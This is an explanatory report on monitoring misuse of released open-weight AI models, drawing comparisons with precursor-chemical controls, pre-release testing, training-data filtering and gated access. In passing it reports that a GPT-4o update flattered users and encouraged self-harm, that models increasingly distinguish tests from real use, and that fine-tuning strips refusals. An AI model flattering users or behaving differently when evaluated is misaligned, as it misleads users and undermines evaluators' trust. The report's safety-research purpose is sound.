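# Monitoring misuse of AI models after their weights are released

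## What developers can no longer see, and how chemical controls work

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine what it produces from a given input. Anyone who has the weights can run, copy and change the model. Some developers instead keep the weights on their own servers and offer access through a website or an API, which lets software send requests and receive answers.

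A company that runs its own model can look for customers who use it to write malware or make sexual images of real people, and can close their accounts. Once a developer publishes the weights, other people can run the model on their own machines, and the developer receives no record of what they ask it. Monitoring then depends on evidence that others hold: download counts, uploads of altered versions, the customer records of companies that rent out the model, and harmful output when it surfaces.

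Chemical suppliers have faced a similar problem for much longer than AI developers. They sell goods with ordinary industrial uses that a few buyers turn into drugs or explosives, and they can't see what happens to those goods after delivery. A 1988 UN treaty requires governments to monitor trade in chemicals used to make illegal drugs. Its record gives some idea of which controls work in a large, mostly lawful market, and which of those could work for released model weights.

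### The path from developer to user

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reviewed open-weight models in 2024 and identified three consequences of publishing weights. Other people can customise the model beyond what the developer planned. The developer can no longer control users or see what they do. Users can run the model on computers they choose, without sending data back to the developer.

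Developers usually release a model's weights by uploading them to a hosting platform, a site that stores models for download. The largest is Hugging Face, which holds more than two million models according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). Other people then download the weights and make derivatives. They may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. They may also quantize it (store the weights as less precise numbers so that the model fits on a smaller machine), prune parameters from it or merge it with other models. These last three methods don't need new data. All four take far less money, skill and computing power than training a model from scratch.

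A derivative does not have to contain the original model. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a person trains a small add-on file that changes a limited set of weights and works only with the base model. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) explain in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* that a few images and consumer hardware are enough to make one, and that people share these files separately from the base model. The platform that stores an add-on may therefore hold only part of the system that someone eventually runs.

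The next step may be an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own machines and sells access to them. A software firm builds an application on that service, and a member of the public uses the application, often without knowing which model it uses. The path can be much shorter when someone with a good enough computer downloads the file and runs it at home. Even the hosting platform is optional. The French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another and no single party controls distribution.

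Records of these steps are patchy. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), an audit of licences, started from the 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face on August 8, 2025. Only 148,729 of them had at least one "like" from a user. Further filtering left 6,664 models that could be traced from their training data to working software on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and 28,516 applications used those models. The audit had to drop every model without a recorded link to its training data. Its figures therefore describe the well-documented part of the path, and a person who alters a model to do harm has little reason to document the change.

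### What each party can still observe

A developer that hosts its own model can tie activity to customer accounts, log requests and answers, block misuse, and withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the power to withdraw with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights and people were downloading the model from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. A developer can still ask platforms to stop offering a file, which slows its spread according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*,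 but copies that people have already downloaded keep working.

Even when developers host a model, they have only a partial view of how it is used. They can log a request but often have to guess its purpose. A question about a software flaw reads much the same whether the person asking wants to repair the flaw or exploit it.

After release, each party on the path sees a different slice:

| Party | What it can observe | What it normally cannot observe |
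|---|---|---|
| Developer that hosts its own model | Accounts, requests, answers, patterns of use over time | The user's purpose; what happens to an answer afterwards |
| Developer that publishes weights | Public download counts, derivatives that name the model as their base, contact details if the download is gated | Requests, answers, private copies and private modifications |
| Hosting platform | Uploader accounts, files, download counts, declared base models, example images | Use after download; copies that people pass on elsewhere |
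| Person or firm that modifies the model | Its own training data and changes | Use of the derivative once others have it |
| Inference provider | Customer accounts, volume of requests and, where law and contract allow, their content | The people behind a customer's application; use on other machines |
| Application company | Its own users and what they ask | Earlier changes to the model that nobody recorded |
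| User who runs the model locally | Everything on that machine | The history of the file, unless earlier holders wrote it down |

The second row provides less information than it appears to. Most of the public signals come from uploaders, who Mai and colleagues warn can easily falsify them. The signals also vanish when a model moves to a file-sharing site, a private forum or a messaging channel. A gated download, which requires people to give details or accept terms, can record who obtained a file but can't control what they do next. Download counts can understate or overstate use, because a company may download a model once and serve a million people from that copy, while an automated test system may download the same file every night.

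For these reasons, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) focuses on distribution channels rather than developers. Platforms can count downloads, inference providers can count queries or users, and either could publish regular figures. These aggregate counts would show how widely people use a model, but they would not reveal the rare harmful uses that a misuse investigator is looking for.

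Parties also often don't monitor everything they could observe. The best evidence on practice comes from *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, published in March 2026 as report AI 800-4. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops with officials, companies and academics in the spring of 2025. One participant described open-weight models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Other participants reported that many organisations do not check for breaches of their own terms of service, even where downstream users can fine-tune a model to produce child sexual abuse material.

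Some of the reasons developers don't learn about misuse are not technical. Monitoring costs money, and participants in the study by Rao and colleagues doubted that customers would pay for it. Companies have little incentive to publish incidents that embarrass them. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent, and confidentiality agreements with business customers may also prevent sharing. A developer therefore learns how people use its model only if a downstream company monitors that use and reports back. Rao and colleagues collected opinions and published cases, so they could not measure how much misuse goes unseen, but they did find that practitioners had not agreed on who should monitor for it.

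### What openness gives in return

The developer's loss of visibility has benefits, including privacy for users. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers sends no patient records to the developer. The NTIA report states that local use both protects confidential data in fields such as health care and finance and limits the capacity to detect misuse. Any scheme that restored the developer's full view of users would remove this privacy.

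The longest list of benefits of open weights is in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Outsiders can audit an open model for bugs and biases and compare its behaviour with the developer's claims. Some research on how models work internally requires the weights themselves, which an API does not supply. Security teams can adapt a model and run it on their own infrastructure to look for vulnerabilities or respond to an attack, without depending on a few closed providers. Developers can fine-tune models for languages that large companies neglect. People without a reliable internet connection can still use open models. The ability to build and govern AI also spreads beyond a few firms and countries.

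Z.AI publishes open models, so it has an interest in the matter. But the UK AI Security Institute, which studies AI risks, also credits open weights with more transparency, wider testing and less market concentration. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose release let independent researchers do safety research on a system near the frontier. Having only the weights still limits what researchers can do, because they can't reproduce the training from start to finish without the training data and code.

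Both these benefits and the risk depend on how good the open models are. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones and that the gap was narrowing. This gives both defenders and attackers nearly current tools.

### How governments control precursor chemicals

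A precursor is a chemical with lawful uses that people can also use to make drugs, explosives or weapons. Pseudoephedrine, for example, is an ingredient in cold and flu remedies, but illicit laboratories turn it into methamphetamine. Governments that want to keep the remedies on sale allow the trade but try to prevent diversion, the passage of lawfully traded goods into unlawful use. Their controls usually consist of a list of substances, registration or licensing of suppliers, customer screening, record-keeping, reports of suspicious orders, and notice to the importing country before an export.

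Most of that design appears in Article 12 of the 1988 United Nations convention against drug trafficking, which bound 191 states by late 2024. It starts with two lists of substances, Table I and Table II. A government or the International Narcotics Control Board (a 13-member body that oversees the drug treaties) can propose an addition. The Board must find that drug makers frequently use the substance and that the resulting problem is serious enough to warrant international action. It must also consider how much lawful use the substance has and how easily lawful users and drug makers could switch to something else. A UN commission of member states then decides by a two-thirds majority, and the decision takes full effect 180 days after governments receive notice of it.

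Article 12 gives governments wide discretion over domestic suppliers. They may license manufacturers and distributors and stop them from holding more stock than normal business requires. The rules for international trade are stricter. Manufacturers, importers, exporters, wholesalers and retailers must report suspicious orders to the authorities. Commercial documents must name the substance, quantity, exporter and importer, and governments must ensure that these documents are kept for at least two years. Article 12 contains no separate duty to screen customers, but a supplier who knows nothing about a buyer will struggle to recognize a suspicious order, and the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) promotes the "know your client" principle alongside the treaty.

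The last element is the pre-export notice. If an importing country has asked for it, the exporting government must give notice before any Table I substance leaves, naming the seller, the buyer, the quantity, the point of entry and the departure date. The importing government can then check whether the buyer exists and needs the chemical, and object if not. By November 2024, 122 governments had asked for these notices. Governments send them through an online system that the Board has run since 2006. In March 2025 the system enabled authorities to stop three tons of a fentanyl precursor that had been added to Table I only three months earlier, according to the UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026).

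It is harder to establish how often the system catches diversion. INCB reports that exporting countries sent about 34,400 notices in the year to November 2024, and that importing governments objected to 8 percent of them. Most of the objections were administrative, and most of the shipments involved went ahead later. *UN drug alert stops shipment* (Mishra, 2026) counts over 34,000 monitored shipments in 2025, but this figure also measures activity rather than diversion caught. INCB claims that diversion of lawfully produced drugs is "very low", but the claim covers only finished narcotic drugs and medicines, for which governments file estimates of national need, and not precursors.

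The failures are easier to document, and several happened at points where the rules were in force:

- Notices go unread. A 2025 presentation by INCB gives a total of about 500,000 since 2006, of which recipients viewed 85 percent. That leaves some 75,000 that nobody opened.
- Governments do not report. Only 81 of the 191 states sent their annual data on seizures and diversion methods by the June 2024 deadline, and 26 had sent none for ten years or more.
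- Goods disappear before the notice can help. France gave notice of a shipment of 500 kg of ephedrine and 500 kg of pseudoephedrine bound for Libya. The Board believes that someone diverted it inside the European Union.
- Traffickers change the chemical. Incidents that governments shared through the Board's alert system in the year to November 2024 involved 147 substances, and the treaty covered 18 of them.
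- Exemptions leak. Article 12 leaves out pharmaceutical preparations, and seizures of preparations containing pseudoephedrine keep growing. The Board wants governments to control them like the raw material.

### How far the comparison carries

Chemicals and open models pose similar problems for control. Both are dual-use, and lawful users vastly outnumber the others, so a control that treats every customer as a suspect mostly burdens people who have done nothing wrong. Both also pass through intermediaries who each have only part of the relevant information. The chemical system addresses this by requiring every kind of trader to report and by giving the exporter's information to the importer's government. The practice that Rao and colleagues describe has no equivalent to these measures. Substitution occurs in both fields as well. A trafficker may alter a molecule to escape a list, much as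 a person may upload a modified model under a new name.

The physical differences between chemicals and models matter more. A chemical reaction consumes its ingredients, so a drug laboratory has to keep buying them, and each order gives a supplier another chance to become suspicious. Someone who wants a model needs to download it only once, so if screening misses them, there will be no later order to check.

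Quantity is the chemical inspector's most useful clue. Governments send INCB estimates of how much of certain precursors their countries lawfully need in a year, and planned imports above the estimate prompt questions. This check is less reliable when estimates are old, and more than 45 countries and territories have let theirs go out of date. INCB describes the largest illicit laboratories as limited only by their access to enough chemicals and by the workers and logistics to handle them. Quantity can't reveal misuse of model weights, because a student, a hospital and a criminal each need just one copy of the same file.

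Chemical shipments are also easier to intercept than model weights. Three tons of powder need a container, a carrier, customs papers and a port, and officials can seize them on the way. A weight file can cross a border without passing through customs. Someone who downloads a model can also pass it on and keep their own copy, creating another potential supplier, whereas a buyer who resells a chemical has less of it left. Licensing the first supplier therefore achieves much less for weights than for chemicals.

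Supplying computing time for AI models resembles the chemical trade in one respect, which is that customers have to keep buying. Every request to a model uses computing time, and people who lack the machines must buy it from someone. NTIA expects large and heavily used models to depend more on commercial data centres than small ones do, and Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to serve or fine-tune. An inference provider therefore has repeat customers, accounts and volumes, much as a chemical wholesaler does. The similarity doesn't extend to models small enough to run on a home computer, which already include image generators with add-on files trained on consumer hardware.

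## Deciding before release which models need monitoring

Developers have their best chance to limit misuse before they publish a model's weights, because they can still test the model, change it or keep it on their own servers. They also have to decide which models warrant that effort. Governments face a similar choice about which chemicals to control, and their lists of named items can go out of date, as has happened with the ingredients of fentanyl.

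### How the list of fentanyl precursors fell behind

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that hospitals use for severe pain and that illicit laboratories also make. The United States proposed international controls on two of its precursors, NPP and ANPP. States agreed in March 2017, on INCB's recommendation, to add them to Table I of the 1988 convention, and the controls took effect on 18 October (INCB, 2017).

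The controls worked differently for the two chemicals. Exporters gave notice of 900 kg of NPP in the year to November 2024, according to INCB's *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment Frequently Used in the Illicit Manufacture* (2025), and governments reported no notable seizures of it for 2023. Lawful trade in ANPP came to about two grams a year, yet authorities seized more than 580 kg in 2023. INCB suspects that unregistered dealers or a grey market supply ANPP, and pre-export notices cover only shipments by firms that file them.

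Traffickers also moved to chemicals that the UN had not listed. The Government of Canada's *Fentanyl Precursors*, which covers the years to 2024, describes a growing variety of them in Canada, where most of the clandestine laboratories that police dismantled were making fentanyl. States brought three more precursors under control in November 2022 and another two in December 2024. Seven were controlled by May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer*.

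Each addition took time. The 2024 listings took effect more than eight months after states voted for them that March. US authorities had already seized 2.5 tons of one of the two chemicals in 2023, on its way to Mexico. That year they also reported 6 kg of a "masked" relative of the other, designed to escape controls that the UN had not yet imposed. INCB's *Precursors 2021* calls the listing of individual substances "often reactive in nature".

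Listing a precursor late can still help. In March 2025, authorities stopped three tons of newly listed precursor, which could have made up to 1.6 billion lethal doses, according to Mishra.

Governments have begun to control whole families of related chemicals so that a small change to a molecule no longer takes it off the list. The 2024 decision included two such families, with 16 precursors of amphetamine-type drugs, and INCB called it the first of its kind. The United States, Canada, Argentina, Mexico and China already have family controls in national law, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The Commission wants the power to list families too, with exemptions for specific lawful substances and a general ban on precursors that have no use outside research. Two committees of the European Parliament backed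 the draft by 85 votes to four in November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026). Most of it would apply only three years after it becomes law, according to the UK Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation/Documents* (2026). The EU still adds substances one at a time, including nine from September 2026 that its drugs agency had assessed (EUDA, 2026).

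Family controls cause little disruption when nobody has a lawful use for the chemicals, as was true of all 16 amphetamine precursors. For unlisted chemicals with ordinary uses, INCB relies more on voluntary measures. It keeps a surveillance list whose definitions cover derivatives, and exporting governments can send notices about these chemicals through a separate online system. By late 2024, 66 importing governments were receiving these notices.

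A list of named AI models would be even easier to evade than a list of named chemicals, because someone could alter a model and release the copy under a new name. Defining families of models is also difficult. Chemists can define a family by the structure of its molecules, but two models with the same structure may differ greatly in what they can do. Developers therefore have to judge a model by how much training it received, what it can do, and what its release would add to what is already available.

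### Tests before release

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a typical language model, engineers estimate it as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the individual weights) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Developers know both numbers before training begins, so compute can indicate early which models need close testing. Some laws set compute thresholds for this purpose.

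Compute is only a rough guide to danger. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others. It treats size as a useful but imperfect proxy, since much larger models are often more capable. The formula also ignores the content of the training text, so a model trained on virology papers can get the same figure as one trained without them. A compute threshold would also miss the small image generators that people can adapt at home to make sexual images of real people.

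Capability tests measure what a model can do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes three common methods: automated tests, attempts by experts to obtain harmful help, and "uplift" trials that measure how much a model improves people's performance. A bad result is strong evidence of danger, but testers may have missed a better way to use the model, so a good result is weaker evidence of safety. In February 2026, after extensive tests, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Tse and colleagues note that models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

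Open weights also let other people change a model after it has been tested. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's training to refuse. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to attack their own models before release, by fine-tuning them for harm and editing their weights, and to measure what the altered versions can do. Tests on the unaltered model give only a lower bound on those capabilities, and the gap widens as models grow. Most attackers don't need the skill to alter a model themselves, because one capable team can remove its safeguards and upload the result for everyone else.

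Even a worst-case test doesn't settle whether a release would make the world more dangerous. For that, developers estimate marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Nobody can observe both of these worlds, so developers compare test scores instead, and the result depends on which models they compare. Existing open models are a fairer baseline than closed ones, because closed models come with controls on their users that disappear when the same ability can be downloaded. A developer whose new open model only matches a closed one might therefore wrongly conclude that releasing it adds no risk. Zhang notes that developers often struggle to establish a shared baseline, and Tse and colleagues find that most evaluations still make no systematic comparison.

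### The gpt-oss and Inkling assessments

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking tasks, then compared it with other open and closed models to estimate the marginal risk of release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues report that the trained model did worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its own "high" risk level in both fields.

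On one test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model, according to Zhang, and the leading open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. The best models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. Zhang says the study found that the release could add new biological capabilities. Wallace and colleagues wrote, more mildly, that gpt-oss might marginally increase what open models could do in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI went ahead with the release.

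Thinking Machines, an American AI company, made a similar assessment of Inkling and Inkling-Small in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three rounds of tests. Staff first tested what the models knew about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. Staff also asked directly for harmful content, set tasks that involved software tools, and compared how the models responded to harmful prompts and to similar but harmless ones in 17 languages.

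Four outside organisations then received early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users, including ones about suicide and child safety. FAR.AI tried to draw out weapons and hacking skills, while Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage by the models themselves. Finally, Thinking Machines trained versions that complied with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and hacking tests on them.

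In all three rounds, the models performed much like existing open ones. The company also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make existing dangerous abilities easier to use. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

This conclusion is plausible for a model that Thinking Machines places behind the frontier, but the fine-tuning test seems milder than OpenAI's. Training a model to comply shows what it can already do, whereas Wallace and colleagues also trained theirs to get better at the dangerous tasks, as a skilled attacker might. Thinking Machines also reports its findings without scores, so an outsider can't tell how closely Inkling matched the other models. The company hasn't decided what evidence should stop a release, but promises a more detailed framework that will cover this.

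### Turning test results into a release decision

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | What the developer finds | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even after others remove the safeguards or train the model for harm | Publishes the weights with documentation and follows their effects through available feedback channels |
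| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take extra measures | Restricts or stages the release, or offers a hosted service while it evaluates the weights |
| Red | The model crosses a "red line" for an unacceptable outcome, for example in biological or cyber attacks | Suspends the release and evaluates the model again |

Tse and colleagues ask developers to choose a zone by considering where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after hostile fine-tuning, and how well society could absorb the harm. Better software defences or mandatory checks on orders for synthetic DNA could therefore make a given model safer to release. The same ability calls for more caution in an open model than in a closed one, because the developer can't add customer checks or filters once the weights are released.

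The scheme has no formula for weighing the four considerations, so two developers with identical test results could choose different zones. Developers also normally choose the zones for their own models. The scheme covers only models near the frontier, so a small image generator with a long record of abuse falls outside it. Hosting platforms would need to monitor such models because of how people use them, regardless of their capability scores.

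The zones help direct monitoring. A green-zone model still needs some follow-up, since the tests may have missed something. In the yellow zone, the developer can learn from how people use a hosted version before it gives up control by releasing the weights. If new evidence moves a published model into the red zone, it is up to platforms, inference providers and others who can still limit its use to respond.

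### When small increases add up

Every release in a series can pass a marginal-risk test while the total risk keeps rising, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose each developer may release a model that scores up to 5 percent higher on a dangerous task than the best open model. After ten releases at that limit, the best open model would score about 63 percent higher than at the start (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). OpenAI accepted a possible marginal increase in biological capability when it released gpt-oss. By July 2026, gpt-oss was among the open models to which a new model such as Inkling could be compared.

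The objection is weaker if a release adds nothing, which is what Thinking Machines says it found. But tests can't reliably distinguish no increase from a small one. If a test has a margin of error of a few points, each release in a series could bring a real increase and still be judged "comparable".

Those who favour assessing marginal risk can reply that higher scores don't necessarily mean more harm. Security teams use open models too, and a hacking skill loses value once companies have patched the flaws it exploits. Thinking Machines argues that a model too risky to release today may become safer as defences improve. That could be right, but it depends on defenders keeping pace with attackers. Zhang cites early polling of experts that suggests attackers may have the advantage in cybersecurity, at least in the short term.

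Tse and colleagues accept that small increases can compound, and they ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. But their framework also allows lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier, so as that frontier advances, a model with the same dangerous ability qualifies for less scrutiny. A fixed red line avoids this problem because it doesn't move when competitors release stronger models. Developers could also compare new models with open models from a set date, as well as with current ones, to see the cumulative increase since that date.

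### Whether it helps to control one model when a similar one is free

Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. If the two are equivalent, the more cautious company's restraint does little to stop a determined attacker, who will download the other model.

When substitutes exist, controls on chemicals work better than controls on models, because a trafficker who loses a shipment has to buy a replacement, while a person who can't get one model loses only the time it takes to find another.

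Holding a model back matters most when it would be the first free model with a particular dangerous ability, because defenders gain time to prepare even if a competitor catches up within months. It can also matter when existing models have the same ability but are harder to run or customise, since the new model may bring that ability to people who could not use it before. Thinking Machines was therefore right to test for more than a new maximum score.

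The case for restraint also depends on what other developers do. If each developer justifies its release by pointing to the others, the least cautious one sets the standard for all. The UN can avoid this problem for chemicals because its listings bind nearly every country. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding when to release advanced models openly. Until one exists, monitoring a single model among several equivalents will miss most misuse, and platforms and inference providers would do better to watch for harmful activity across all of them.

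### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Developers can reduce the need for monitoring by preventing a model from learning dangerous material. A model trained to refuse questions about biological weapons may still contain the answers, and an attacker only has to remove the refusals to get them. If the developer filtered the relevant documents out of the training data, the attacker has to train the model on the subject.

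In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after filtering out text related to biological threats from the training data. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. This was more than ten times better than existing methods that developers apply after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. By contrast, Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods for making a finished model "unlearn" something.

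If filtering works as well on larger models, an amateur who removed a model's refusals would still get little help with biological weapons. Monitoring could then concentrate on the smaller number of people with the data and expertise to put the missing knowledge back.

O'Brien and colleagues found that a model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or through a search tool. Researchers also don't know exactly which documents produce which abilities, or how to identify those documents reliably at scale. Thinking Machines considers biology a promising case because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific experimental findings, but warns that a capable model might work out what the developer removed. Hacking looks harder to filter because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. Fraud and making sexual images of real people require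 no rare knowledge, so filtering out weapons research would not reduce the need to monitor for them.

Developers have to filter the data before they train the model, but most of the tests described above come afterwards. A company that discovers dangerous knowledge in a finished model would have to retrain it from the start to get the protection that filtering provides.

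## Screening recipients and opening access in stages

A developer releasing a model can still choose who gets it first and what they must do to get it. It can ask applicants for their names, check those names against identity documents, ask why they want the model, or let people use and retrain the model without giving them the file. Chemical sellers have used similar checks for decades. Their experience is most useful for dealing with people who lie on a form to hide bad intentions.

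### How the EU screens buyers of explosives precursors

Terrorists used homemade explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017, according to the European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025). A 2013 EU law already restricted private purchases of the ingredients, but countries could still let the public buy them under a licensing or registration system. After the Paris and Brussels attacks, the Commission concluded that the chemicals "remained too easily available", according to its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)209* (2018). *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) replaced the 2013 law because, according to its preamble, the older controls had not adequately prevented criminals from acquiring the ingredients.

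The new rules treat private and professional buyers differently. A member of the public needs a licence to buy certain chemicals above a set concentration. According to the European Parliament, the authorities consider whether the applicant needs the chemical, could use a weaker product or another substance instead, and has criminal convictions anywhere in the EU. They can't grant licences for sodium chlorate and three related salts, because private buyers have no legitimate use for strong versions. Countries may also choose not to issue any licences. The European Commission lists 28 national regimes, of which 17 ban private sales and eight license them, though Portugal does so for only one substance.

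Professional buyers don't need a licence. They give the seller an end-use declaration saying what they will do with the chemical, and the seller has to judge whether that use fits the buyer's trade. A farmer counts as a professional however small the farm, but a seller should turn away a firm whose line of work doesn't normally involve the chemical. Sellers also report suspicious transactions, and they keep records of their transactions because someone may build a bomb long after buying the ingredients.

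Online marketplaces have lighter duties because they only connect buyers with sellers. They must tell sellers about the rules, help them comply (for instance with tools for verifying licences), and detect and report suspicious transactions, but they don't have to check anyone's identity or licence themselves. The European Union rules out a general duty to monitor the site, and a marketplace with reasonable procedures isn't liable for a sale it missed.

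Hugging Face has a similar role when it offers a gated download. It supplies the form and stores the file, while the developer decides what to ask and whether to approve each applicant by hand. The EU rules suggest that such a platform could do more without taking over the developer's job.

It is still unclear whether the 2019 rules have kept precursors from bomb makers. The Commission adopted a monitoring programme in 2020, held a public consultation in the spring of 2025, and was still evaluating the law that November. Counts of licences and reports would show how much the system is used. Test purchases, in which an inspector poses as a customer with an invented business, would give better evidence of whether sellers notice a lie. A developer could test its own screening just as easily by submitting made-up applications and counting how many its reviewers approve.

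### How false end-use statements defeated controls on thiodiglycol

Makers of inks and textile dyes use thiodiglycol as a solvent. It is also a precursor of mustard gas, which Iraq used against Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s. The United States restricted exports of the chemical to Iraq and Iran, so anyone buying it in the United States for either country had to hide where it was going.

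Alcolac, a chemical company in Baltimore, sold large amounts of thiodiglycol in 1987 and 1988 to trading firms that lied about its destination. Some of the chemical went through Europe and Jordan to Iraq, and some went to Iran. In 1989 Alcolac pleaded guilty to breaking US export law.

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, was involved in several of the shipments from Baltimore. He also bought thiodiglycol in Japan, and in all he supplied Iraq with more than 1,100 tonnes of it. He later said he had believed it was for the textile industry, but Dutch judges rejected that explanation. A court in The Hague convicted him in 2005 of complicity in war crimes, and after appeals he received a sentence of sixteen and a half years.

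Van Anraat's story was plausible because textile makers do use thiodiglycol. A false purpose is easy to write down, but checking it may require visiting a factory in another country, and a seller who wants the business has little reason to pay for that. A well-chosen lie would also pass the EU's test of whether a purpose fits the customer's trade. The seller's best remaining clue was the quantity ordered, which a developer distributing weights doesn't have.

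Trade and customs records did help prosecutors reconstruct the sales almost twenty years later, because a tonne of thiodiglycol listed on a bill of lading could only have come from one seller and gone to one buyer. Records of who downloaded a model are much weaker evidence, since every recipient holds the same file and can copy it.

### What a developer can ask before handing over the weights

Developers can choose among several kinds of gate, which differ in how much they ask of the recipient:

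| Type of access | What the recipient does | What the developer learns | How a dishonest person gets round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click-through terms | Ticks a box | That an account accepted the terms | Ticks the box |
| Contact details | Gives a name, an email address and perhaps an employer | Where to send notices, if the details are real | Invents them |
| Verified identity | Shows an official document or an institutional account | Who received this copy | Uses another person's identity, or gets a copy from someone else |
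| Approval by purpose | Describes a project to a reviewer | What the recipient claims to be doing | Describes a plausible lawful project |
| Vetted-researcher access | Passes a background check, then studies the weights under agreed conditions | Who the researcher is and, if the work happens on the developer's machines, what they do | Copies the file, if the conditions allow it |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Trains and runs the model on the provider's machines | The training data, the requests and the answers | Disguises the data or spreads the work over several accounts |

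Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, uses one of the lighter access gates. Anyone downloading version 1.5 from Hugging Face must first accept an acceptable use policy. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) says the gate is meant to record that people accepted the policy and to let the developers reach them with updates.

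The second purpose is probably the more valuable. One early tester found a faulty configuration in the larger model that let it keep generating text after calling a software tool and make up the tool's result. If a similar fault turns up after release, the developers can write to the people who got the model through the gated release, but not to everyone running it. The Apache 2.0 licence lets recipients pass on copies, so other people can lawfully obtain the model without giving anyone their details.

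Apertus also had an earlier, smaller stage, in which 15 organisations tested the weights a month before release, with about 50 engineers and experts taking part. They mainly checked whether the models ran properly on different systems, while other outside testers evaluated safety. Such early access improves a release, but people checking software compatibility are unlikely to learn much about how criminals would use the models.

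Meta screened recipients more strictly for its first LLaMA model in February 2023. Researchers from universities, governments, civil society and industry laboratories had to apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case whether to grant access. About a week after the announcement, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a BitTorrent download. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing them. Meta had checked whether applicants were researchers, but this check could not stop an approved researcher from leaking the weights.

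### The chance that nobody leaks

Suppose a developer gives the weights to N people and each of them leaks the file with probability p. If they act independently, the chance that none of them leaks it is

(1 − p)^N

If each recipient independently has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking the weights, the chance that nobody leaks them falls below 50 percent at 693 recipients. It is about 37 percent for 1,000 recipients and about 0.005 percent for 10,000.

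| Chance that one recipient leaks | 50 recipients | 1,000 recipients | 10,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 61% | 0.004% | practically zero |

A group the size of the Apertus testers could therefore plausibly keep a file private for a while. For a 95 percent chance of no leak among 1,000 people, each person's probability of leaking the file would have to be no more than about 1 in 19,500. No application form could show that a stranger is that unlikely to leak it. That probability should also include theft from a careless recipient's computer, which a background check does even less to prevent.

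The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that recipients act independently. They all hold the same model, so whatever tempts one of them to leak it will tempt the others too. Suppose a model is equally likely to be so dull that nobody will leak it or attractive enough to raise p to 0.2 percent. The average p is still 0.1 percent, but the chance of no leak among 10,000 people is now about 50 percent instead of 0.005 percent. This does little to help a developer, because the models worth guarding tend to be the attractive ones. At 0.2 percent, the chance of no leak among 1,000 recipients is below 14 percent.

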